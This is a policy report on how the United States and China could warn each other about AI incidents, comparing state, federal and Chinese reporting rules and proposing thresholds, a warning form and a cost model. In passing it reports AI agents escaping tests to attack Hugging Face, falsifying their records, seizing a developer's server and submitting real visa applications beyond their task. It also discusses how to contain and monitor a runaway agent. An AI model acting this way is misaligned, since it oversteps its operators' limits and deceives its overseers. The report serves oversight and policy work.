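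The figures also cover every kind of espionage, while the 2015 promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. After the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Lawfare notes that the victims included American semiconductor firms. Because a break-in at a chip company might have a military purpose, it does not prove that Beijing broke its promise, and outsiders cannot easily judge compliance.

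The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) reads FireEye's analysis as giving the agreement only a small effect. There are several other explanations:

- American pressure. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the Obama administration took the decline as proof that their approach had worked.
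- Public exposure. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, pointed to China's embarrassment over a 2013 report that traced hacking to a particular military unit, as well as to the 2014 charges, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.
- Reform inside China. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes.
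- Better technique. A FireEye analyst told Infosecurity Magazine's *China Still Poses Major Cyber Threat Despite Drop in US Attacks* that China was probably going through a multi-year effort to make its cyber program better organised, so fewer break-ins need not mean less ambition.

The timing best fits pressure and internal reform. NDTV reports that the steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, just before the signing, when Washington was threatening sanctions. The agreement may still have mattered, since the prospect of a summit set a deadline for that threat and gave Xi a way to avoid sanctions. But FireEye found no coordinated change across the groups, which is hard to reconcile with one clear order from China's leadership.

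FireEye's figures cover less than nine months after the signing, too short a time to show a lasting change. The Trump administration replaced the ministerial dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 but did not become regular. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise on commercial theft.

The arrangement could lapse without either government formally withdrawing. The published terms had no notice period and no penalty for missing a meeting, so officials could just stop arranging meetings. The 2026 AI channel has the same weakness.

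### Authority over machines and authority over people

The registries could block Conficker's domain names because they ran the systems that made those names work. They did not have to find the worm's author, and the group never did. A registry could also check whether a name was on the list and confirm that the block had worked.

Under the 2015 agreement, one government could request much more of the other. If American officials traced a theft to a computer in China, they needed Chinese officials to investigate people there who might have been working for the Chinese government. The Chinese delegation included the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, and the American delegation also included intelligence agencies. Neither side could easily tell whether the other had tried and failed to find the culprit or had refused to look.

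This difference is a reason to ask for the narrowest useful action. A request to suspend an account and keep its records resembles the one made to CNNIC, while a request to find out who launched an AI agent resembles those of 2015. A company can suspend the account and keep the records before anyone agrees on who is responsible.

Political backing would still help with the narrow request. The Conficker group could neither provide the court orders that some registries wanted nor compel anyone to clean an infected computer. Two governments could agree in advance which companies may act on a technical request, how long they may do so, and who pays if the request was mistaken.

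### An agent that changes during the response

The method that worked best against Conficker, listing in advance the domains it would contact, would probably fail against an AI agent. Defenders could prepare these lists months ahead because the worm followed a fixed calculation that only a person could change. They couldn't do this for an agent that chooses its next server according to what it finds. Such an agent might also react to countermeasures within minutes, while Conficker's author took days or weeks.

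Cutting off communications would also achieve less against an AI agent than it did against Conficker. Infected computers that could not reach Conficker's author received no new orders, but an agent on a rented server can make its own decisions and may continue its task after losing all contact. Responders would have to remove it from the machines, which the Conficker group failed to do with the worm. The group's advice to start cleaning up early therefore matters more for AI.

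Advance permission would also work well for loss of control over AI. After Conficker, ICANN created a fast procedure to let registries depart from their contracts during a security threat, and it can also approve steps they have already taken. Cloud providers could have similar permission to suspend service briefly. This permission should cover the resources an AI agent needs, such as computing power and working accounts, because a fixed list of addresses would soon be out of date.

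Responders would also need to keep monitoring an agent while they block it. The servers that received connections from computers infected with Conficker also collected data, which members checked for signs that the worm had changed. The 2015 promise to provide updates would be useful here, with a deadline in hours, because an accurate description of an agent might be out of date by the end of the day.

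Responders must keep their communications private. By late March 2009, the group's main mailing list had at least 300 members, some of whom feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group moved sensitive work to smaller lists and vetted their members anew. An AI agent with a stolen email password could read such messages as they arrive, so the two governments would need a communication line that does not run through the affected networks.

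Finally, both governments would need enough paid staff to work in shifts. Many members of the Conficker group worked nights and weekends alongside full-time jobs, and several named burnout as one of the group's main problems. They suggested paying two or three people to handle daily tasks and double-check the lists. An AI agent that keeps changing tactics would wear out a volunteer group faster than Conficker did.

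## Reporting and emergency plans inside the United States and China

A government can only warn another about incidents it knows of, and it usually hears about an AI incident from the company whose system caused it or the organisation it affected. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of breakouts weeks or months after they happened, some only after independent researchers had found them. If the United States and China promise to warn each other within hours, each will need its own companies to report incidents even sooner.

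In the United States, the legal duties to report AI incidents come from two states. The White House also demands reports but has no clear way to enforce this. China has much shorter deadlines and a direct channel to top officials, but its rules were written for cyber incidents and don't always fit an AI system that acts on its own.

### What California and New York require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

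1. Someone gets at a model's trained parameters without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

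The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model in a specified way, such as the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four triggers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state amended the act to align it with California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), sets stricter deadlines than California's.

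| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives the usual report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
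| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's wording about reasonable belief is valuable because it prevents a developer from putting off the deadline by continuing to investigate. Both states also let developers amend a report later.

The triggers are a bigger problem. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth trigger could have applied. Some of the agents falsified their records during a test that was not designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI could still have argued that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Australian portal breach fits none of the four triggers on the facts made public. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California does not require a company to report even a specific and substantial danger to public safety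 before it causes harm. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, which might reveal a problem earlier, but by default they are due only every three months.

A report made to a state may also never reach the federal government. California's officials "may" forward it after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or national security, and New York's office has similar discretion. Neither law sets a deadline for forwarding reports. California can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own reporting rule. A federal guidance document could qualify, and a developer that chose to follow it but then failed to comply would be violating California law.

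### What Washington asks for

A US executive order issued in June 2026 on testing AI models before release relies on companies to volunteer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process between the White House and AI companies in August, many details of which were confidential.

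On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them at the signing. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, work with independent auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they have since agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor might well notice something a company has missed, but none of these promises includes reporting incidents to the government.

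Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, and looked for the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just created, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm.

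The Super Intelligence Force called incident reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that its statement named no penalties and no means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies may comply anyway, since the government is a customer and can make it harder for them to operate. But the demand has no statute behind it and sets no deadline in hours, so it is a weak basis for a US promise to Beijing.

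Existing federal cyber law doesn't fill the gap. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The law mainly covers victims, so a power company might have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the agent's developer would not necessarily have to. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge.

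On 16 October, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a better definition as part of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. The visa applications, the Hugging Face attack and the portal breach all look like clear cases. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

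The definition would be harder to use between governments because it excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent read. An official deciding whether to call Beijing often can't tell whether an attacker was involved, though an engineer sorting cases afterwards can.

The practices also call for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and report incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. Mandatory reporting is less advanced. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a reporting process, and four weeks later he was still describing progress on national standards.

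### Who could take the call in Washington

Asia Society found that no American body clearly owned this kind of diplomacy with China. The Super Intelligence Force has since added another candidate.

| Body | Reason to choose it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Bessent leads the talks and has access to Trump | Finance and trade are its main business |
| Commerce's AI centre, part of NIST | It tests models and knows the developers | It can't give companies orders, and its department writes the chip controls |
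| CISA | It handles cyber incidents at all hours | Its binding orders reach only federal civilian agencies |
| NSA | It has technical experts and a new Super Intelligence Security Center | It spies on China |
| Super Intelligence Force | It answers to the president and his chief of staff | It is a group of advisers, led by the intelligence chief |

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seems to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

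The force has the strongest claim to make the decisions. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter requires it to review how the government learns of incidents and to recommend a stronger federal response. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* adds that the force has set up a committee on reporting and response. But it would be an odd choice to staff the line itself, because a Chinese official who reported an embarrassing accident would be reporting it to the head of American intelligence. The force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

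CISA looks like the most practical choice to run the duty desk, with specialists from the Commerce centre on call and the force deciding what to send. The State Department could run it instead, since it already runs the nuclear risk reduction centre. Either agency would need clear instructions from the president, which may be slow to come. Cybernews reports that Trump said on 29 September, days after agreeing to the dialogue, that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

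### China's plans and its deadlines

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes this as a sign that the authorities have real catastrophes in mind, not just faulty software. That seems a fair reading of their concern, but the listing alone gives officials no instructions for responding when an AI agent escapes.

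A national standards committee and China's computer emergency team published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, calls for more consensus on tackling the risk together, and proposes grading risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence. It is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

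The same committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services that month. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The scheme is well suited to AI services open to the public, but less so to agents in internal tests, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

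China's binding deadlines come from the cyber incident reporting measures of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which took effect on 1 November 2025. A critical infrastructure operator must report a sufficiently serious incident to its sector's regulator and the police within one hour. If the incident is major, the regulator must tell the CAC and the public security ministry in Beijing within half an hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office, which has one hour to pass on a major case. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts and add the rest later.

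Under China's rules, news of a major incident at an ordinary company should reach Beijing within five hours. The route from there to the leadership is short because the CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs. California's law gives companies 15 days to make even the first report to the state.

The comparison makes China's reporting system look somewhat stronger than it is. The measures cover events that damage networks, systems or data, and grade their seriousness by effects such as personal data leaked or money lost. An AI agent that escapes and quietly rents servers may not count as a reportable incident. Officials can also miss or ignore deadlines, as the first weeks of Covid-19 suggest. No published AI case shows whether the reporting route works in practice.

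China's Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025, includes AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. This gives regulators a stronger legal basis for adding AI rules later, but the study describes no separate deadline for reporting an AI system that has escaped control.

### Who does what in Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates cybersecurity work, registers generative AI services before the public can use them and receives incident reports. The industry ministry oversees telecommunications and runs a national database of software flaws. The public security ministry investigates cybercrime, and the state security ministry handles espionage, so both would want a role if a foreign AI agent appeared on a Chinese network. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together research institutions and represents China in exchanges with foreign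 AI safety institutes, but it cannot regulate companies.

China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 shows how the work is divided. Companies and local governments had rushed to adopt the agent. In February the industry ministry warned through its database that OpenClaw might act without authorisation because of misleading instructions, bad configuration or a takeover by an attacker. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour and shut it down if they found any, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

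The authorities reacted quickly to OpenClaw, although it had caused nothing like the catastrophes in the emergency plan. But a foreign official who wanted to discuss it would have had several offices to choose from. The CAC, supported by the emergency team, seems the natural point of contact for AI incidents because it already receives reports. However, its other main job is censorship, and the commerce ministry has been keeping the follow-up to the September talks within the trade mechanism. The association would be better suited to helping experts compare methods than to taking emergency calls.

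### Safety policies for Chinese developers

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, whose authors mostly work at Chinese universities, recommends that developers do more of this planning themselves. Under a frontier safety policy, a company says in advance how it will test for dangerous capabilities, what results would count as crossing a threshold, and what it will do then. The paper recommends that regulators require such a policy before registering a new model, and that each policy set several thresholds above the model's current abilities so that the company has a plan before a threshold is reached.

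It also recommends adding tests for catastrophic risks to the checks a model must pass before release. Regulators could start with the tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. Developers would have a dedicated channel for disclosing incidents to the authorities, and computing providers would monitor for signs that a model is copying itself. The paper also suggests regular exercises, as well as reviews that look for failures without punishing the people involved.

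A good reason to make the policies compulsory is that voluntary promises seem to weaken in both countries when competition gets tougher. Three Chinese companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Five of the other 17 signatories hadn't either. The study also cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

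According to the study, these policies mainly help with prevention and monitoring, so they are more like fire-resistant building codes than fire escapes. A joint procedure is closer to a fire escape, but a Chinese regulator that had read a company's policy would know what the company's model could do and understand a report about it more quickly.

### From detection to shutdown

The table follows the steps of a joint procedure through each country's existing arrangements.

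| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Companies monitor their own agents and hire auditors | Companies monitor their own services, following official guidelines |
| Judge | State laws look for death, injury, mass damage or dangerous deception. Voluntary federal practices look for uninstructed actions | Cyber rules look at damage. AI guidelines add four levels of severity |
| Report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, "immediately" to the White House | One to four hours for serious cyber incidents |
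| Establish the cause | Federal practices ask companies to preserve evidence and find the root cause | Operators add the cause to their report once they know it |
| Contain | Mostly left to the company | Regulators can order a service suspended |
| Prevent escalation | No published procedure for AI | No published procedure for AI |
| Review | After-action reports, plus yearly anonymised summaries by the states | A recovery phase in the guidelines |

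The two countries differ most on containment. Neither state law lets an official order a developer to switch off a model, and California can only sue for a penalty afterwards. At the federal level, the force's charter refers to existing authorities, which are poorly suited to containing AI systems. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or under threat of one, but Congress wrote it long before cloud computing. A court order is a narrower option. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a judge's permission, had removed Chinese hackers' software from hundreds of American routers. A judge might approve a similar operation against a runaway agent if investigators could identify the machines it was running on.

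Chinese officials have more power to intervene than their American counterparts. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. During a major security incident, the Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to restrict network communications in an area with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. These powers were not designed for AI agents in private tests either, but few Chinese companies would refuse an official request to shut one down.

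An American company would probably cooperate too, at least with its own system. A cloud provider would be harder to persuade if the US government asked it to disconnect a paying customer because a foreign government said an agent was on the provider's servers. The provider could be sued if the warning was wrong, and would reasonably want a legal order first. Beijing could issue one sooner than Washington could, so China could more easily keep a promise of joint containment.

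### Experts without authority

In both countries, the officials who understand AI agents best usually have no power to give orders. The US Commerce Department's AI centre can advise a company to stop an agent, and China's standards committee can recommend that companies monitor their agents. California's emergency office, which has much more experience with wildfires than with agent logs, will receive incident reports, but LawAI finds it unclear what consequences those reports will have. A senior official who could order a data centre to disconnect a customer may not know whether that would stop the agent or just destroy the evidence.

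Moving all the experts into one agency would take years. Each government could more quickly decide which official can order containment and which specialist that official has to call first. The specialist would need access to the developer's engineers, and the official would need permission to act before a minister or the president is briefed. Exercises would soon show whether the two could reach each other on a weekend.

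### Companies that fear their own reports

Hoefer points out that a candid report can include exactly what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Those details help prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want them. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a Justice Department body, announced in November, that coordinates AI prosecutions and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Company lawyers will notice that the office asking for candour is in direct contact with prosecutors.

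The task force seems aware of the problem. In November it urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. The Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News presents this as a way to get AI companies to report. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. CNA's account of the same meeting also focuses on critical infrastructure providers, so victims look like the main beneficiaries. If so, a developer whose agent caused the damage would gain much less.

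An incident channel with Beijing gives companies another reason to withhold information about incidents. A developer that reports to California knows the state may forward the report to Washington, and neither state law says what federal officials may tell a foreign government. Clayton has said that AI companies must guard against commercial and state-sponsored espionage. In October the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms, though Clayton did not claim that a foreign state was behind it.

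Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. American researchers have argued that Chinese state security can use those reports for hacking. If an American AI agent escaped by using an unknown flaw, its developer might worry that warning Beijing would reveal the flaw to Chinese intelligence before anyone had fixed it. Chinese companies have a similar worry about the NSA, one of the three agencies due to receive reports under the October practices.

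Both governments could reduce these fears by keeping the company's full report at home and having officials write a shorter warning for the other side. The law could also bar officials from sharing model details or unfixed flaws unless the recipient needed them to stop the agent. Companies will probably ask to check the warning before it is sent. Officials should give them an hour at most, because a developer with a veto could delay a warning for as long as OpenAI delayed its email to Australia.

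## Proposed rules for when and how to warn the other side

Once a company has reported an incident to its own government, officials have to decide whether to tell the other country and what to say. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments have published no rules for these warnings, but several researchers have proposed some.

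### A standing dialogue

In September 2026 Godek and Elmgren proposed a US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue with four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely share information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult each other after an incident and review what happened.

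Only the third function deals with warnings directly, but the first matters almost as much. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on his time as a US diplomat to argue that an agreement means little if the two sides define its terms differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that AI should be safe for its users, or that China should be able to protect its technology from foreign threats.

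A coordinating group, led by a representative from each government, would run the dialogue. Its subgroups would bring in technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. Existing defence channels, such as the maritime talks and the defence telephone link, would handle military AI in the physical world. The armed forces would therefore deal with a runaway drone, while the new dialogue would cover an agent loose on a network, even if it belonged to the military.

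The format comes from the 1998 maritime agreement. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Seeing value in the talks probably matters most, since the maritime talks were regular and narrow in scope and Beijing still cancelled them in 2022.

Godek and Elmgren would introduce the dialogue in phases. Definitions seem the natural place to start, because officials must agree on what counts as an incident before they can agree on when to report one. The reviews could also start early, using past incidents. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. OpenAI and METR had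 already published most of the details, so the briefing would have revealed little new information.

### A voluntary channel

Elmgren and Clarissa Koh had described the notification part in more detail after the May summit, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

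Elmgren and Koh argue for a new channel partly because the existing ones are weak. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the people who answer it have no special knowledge of AI. American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision in 2001. Elmgren and Koh would therefore put the new channel in civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political shocks. One option is to have the State Department and the Commerce Department's AI centre run the American side, and the foreign ministry and the CAC, China's internet regulator, run the Chinese side.

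The Commerce centre may be too small for the job. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include") that it has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They add that China has no specialised central body of this kind.

The channel would have three tiers, based on distinctions drawn by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's slides for a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. They distinguish both from incident response. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting",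 because reporting sounds like something a company owes its regulator.

Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. It would be more organised than a bare telephone line but would not create a duty to warn. This makes it easier to agree on. They expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has before, and a government has less to bargain with when it is offering only voluntary participation. However, either side could stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking any promise.

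### Three incidents and five thresholds

The experts VOA interviewed had different ideas about what should trigger a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that seriously harm people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

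The US proposal, which Bessent made in September, covered incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not elaborate on how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Three invented incidents show how far apart these tests are.

- **The portal.** An American company's agent uses a stolen password to read files on a Chinese provincial health portal. It damages nothing and stops after a few hours.
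- **The hospital.** A Chinese company's agent gets out of a test and into an American hospital's network, where it shuts down the computers. Surgeons have to postpone operations.
- **The port.** A criminal gang runs an agent on rented American servers and uses it to halt a large Chinese port for two days. On the first day nobody knows who is behind it.

| Threshold | Portal | Hospital | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
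| Triolo: unauthorized access by an agent | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Don't warn | Warn | Warn |
| Sisson: accident or deliberate attack | Accident | Accident | Attack, but unclear on the first day |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Don't warn | Unclear, as it is one hospital | Warn, unless a state is clearly responsible |
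| Bessent: possible threat to national security | Unclear | Unclear | Probably warn |

Triolo's test would produce the earliest warnings and also the most warnings. It is the easiest to apply because unauthorized access usually leaves a trace in logs. Taken literally, "in either country" would require the US to warn China whenever an American agent broke into an American website, which doesn't concern China unless the agent is likely to go further. The test would work better if it covered only agents that cross from one country's computers to the other's.

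Chan's test would keep the number of warnings down, but they would come late. By the time an agent has shut down a hospital, the hospital's staff know something is wrong, quite possibly before the agent's developer does. A warning at that stage mostly helps to explain the cause, which is still very useful if the victim's government is wondering whether it is under attack.

Sisson's two categories could help officials decide who should handle a case, but not whether to warn. She also says both leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Her categories depend on intent, so an official could not have put the port case in either one on the first day. Elmgren and Koh's proposal has a milder version of this problem, because they would use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents by states. A third category for unknown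 causes would let officials send the message before they know what happened. Sisson's first category may also be too narrow, since an agent can misbehave while working for an ordinary customer, not only in a research laboratory.

"National security" is the most flexible of the five tests, which is probably why a government would propose it. An official who wanted to stay silent about the health portal could reasonably argue that no secrets were lost, and one who wanted to complain could reasonably argue that a foreign system had entered a government network.

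None of these tests would clearly have required a warning on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI knew only that its agents had seized one of its own servers. The list in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) comes closer to requiring one. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security centre at Tsinghua University, proposes that the two governments communicate about "unexpected frontier model behavior" and software vulnerabilities as well as major incidents. A Chinese expert may find this easier to suggest because the best-documented incidents so far involve American models, so Beijing could expect to receive more of these early warnings than it sent.

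The rules could use more than one threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the type of incident and how far the risk has materialised as separate choices. It also discusses using mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. Under US-China rules, an incident that met a narrower version of Triolo's test could require a written notice within a day, and one that met Chan's could require an immediate call. Reporting near misses like the one on 5 July could stay voluntary.

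A threshold is also of little use if nobody can tell when an incident has crossed it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that governments must decide who has access to what data at each stage of an incident. They also want definitions to cover patterns of incidents. The intrusion into the health portal is minor on its own, but twenty like it in a week would not be. Each victim would see only its own intrusion, so somebody has to count them across victims.

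### What a warning would contain

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard form from existing schemes, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents and the AI Incident Database. Those schemes help people record and compare harms, but a duty officer in the middle of an incident needs a shorter form with details engineers can act on. The draft below uses the portal incident as an example and marks which fields could expose secrets.

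| Field | Example | Trade secrets? | Military secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, time and message number | US duty office, 14:10 UTC, first message | No | No |
| Type of event | An agent entered a system without permission | No | No |
| First and last activity seen | 02:00 to 05:30 UTC | No | Yes, if the times show what the sender's intelligence services can detect |
| Systems reached | The portal's address | Seldom | Yes, if the sender learned of them by spying |
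| Identifying traces | An account name and two server addresses | Possibly, if they reveal how a company's network is arranged | Possibly |
| Whether it is still active, and whether anyone can stop it | The company has ended the run | Seldom | Yes, for a weapon |
| Whether it can copy itself | Unknown | Slightly | Yes, for a military system |
| Likelihood and possible harm | Files probably copied, damage unlikely | No | No |
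| Request | Change the password and keep the logs | No | No |
| Number to call, and time of next message | Update within four hours | No | No |
| Optional: the model and its abilities | Left out | Yes | Yes, for a military system |
| Optional: how it got out | Left out | Yes | Yes, if it used a flaw nobody has fixed |

Most of the damage from a misused warning would come from the two optional fields, and the health portal's staff could change the password and check their files without either. Other cases are harder, because the receiver may need to know which flaw an agent used to keep it out.

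The field on whether the model can copy itself takes only a yes or no, because a full account of the model's abilities would interest competitors. From that answer, the receiver can tell whether to search one server or thousands.

The draft has no field for blame, in line with Elmgren and Koh's view that the channel should not be used for attribution or exchanging intelligence. But this leaves out the statement a worried official most wants to read, "No government agency ordered this." The form could include it as an option, provided that nobody is required to accept it as true.

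### An illustration: when it pays to warn

Suppose an American developer suspects that one of its agents is loose on Chinese servers. Sending a warning would do the United States 10 units of harm, through lost secrets and embarrassment. If the danger is real, the warning would prevent 20 units of harm to the United States and 100 to China. These numbers are invented, and the unit is arbitrary.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If the United States considers only its own interests, it warns when

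20*p* > 10, so when *p* is above 50%.

If it counts China's savings too, it should warn when

(20 + 100)*p* > 10, so when *p* is above about 8%.

When the estimated probability is between 8% and 50%, a warning would benefit the two countries together, but the United States has no reason of its own to send one. Engineers' estimates will often fall in that range early in an incident, when a warning can help most.

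#### False alarms

This leaves out what a false alarm costs the receiver. China may have to call in staff and take servers offline for nothing. If each false alarm costs it *F*, the joint interest favours a warning when

120*p* > 10 + *F*(1 − *p*), so when *p* is above (10 + *F*) / (120 + *F*).

With *F* at 20, the joint threshold is about 21%. It would reach 50% only if a false alarm did 100 of harm to China, as much as a timely warning would prevent. That seems unlikely, since China can first respond to a warning by checking logs. If a false alarm does any less harm than that, a self-interested sender warns too rarely.

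Even a good rule would produce many false alarms. Of the warnings sent when the estimated likelihood is just over 21%, nearly four in five would be false. Officials who did not expect this might conclude that the other side was careless or wasting their time, so the form includes a field for likelihood.

#### Reciprocity

Suppose that each country faces one such decision, with *p* at 30% and *F* at 20. The sender of a warning then ends up 4 worse off on average, because it loses 10 by warning and expects to save only 6. The receiver gains 16 on average, because it expects to save 30 and lose 14 to false alarms.

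| | China warns | China stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The US warns** | Each gains 12 | The US loses 4, China gains 16 |
| **The US stays silent** | The US gains 16, China loses 4 | Neither gains |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by 4 if it stays silent than if it warns, and the same is true of China. If both stay silent for this reason, each ends up 12 worse off than if both had warned. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is also how Li Yan sees the AI race.

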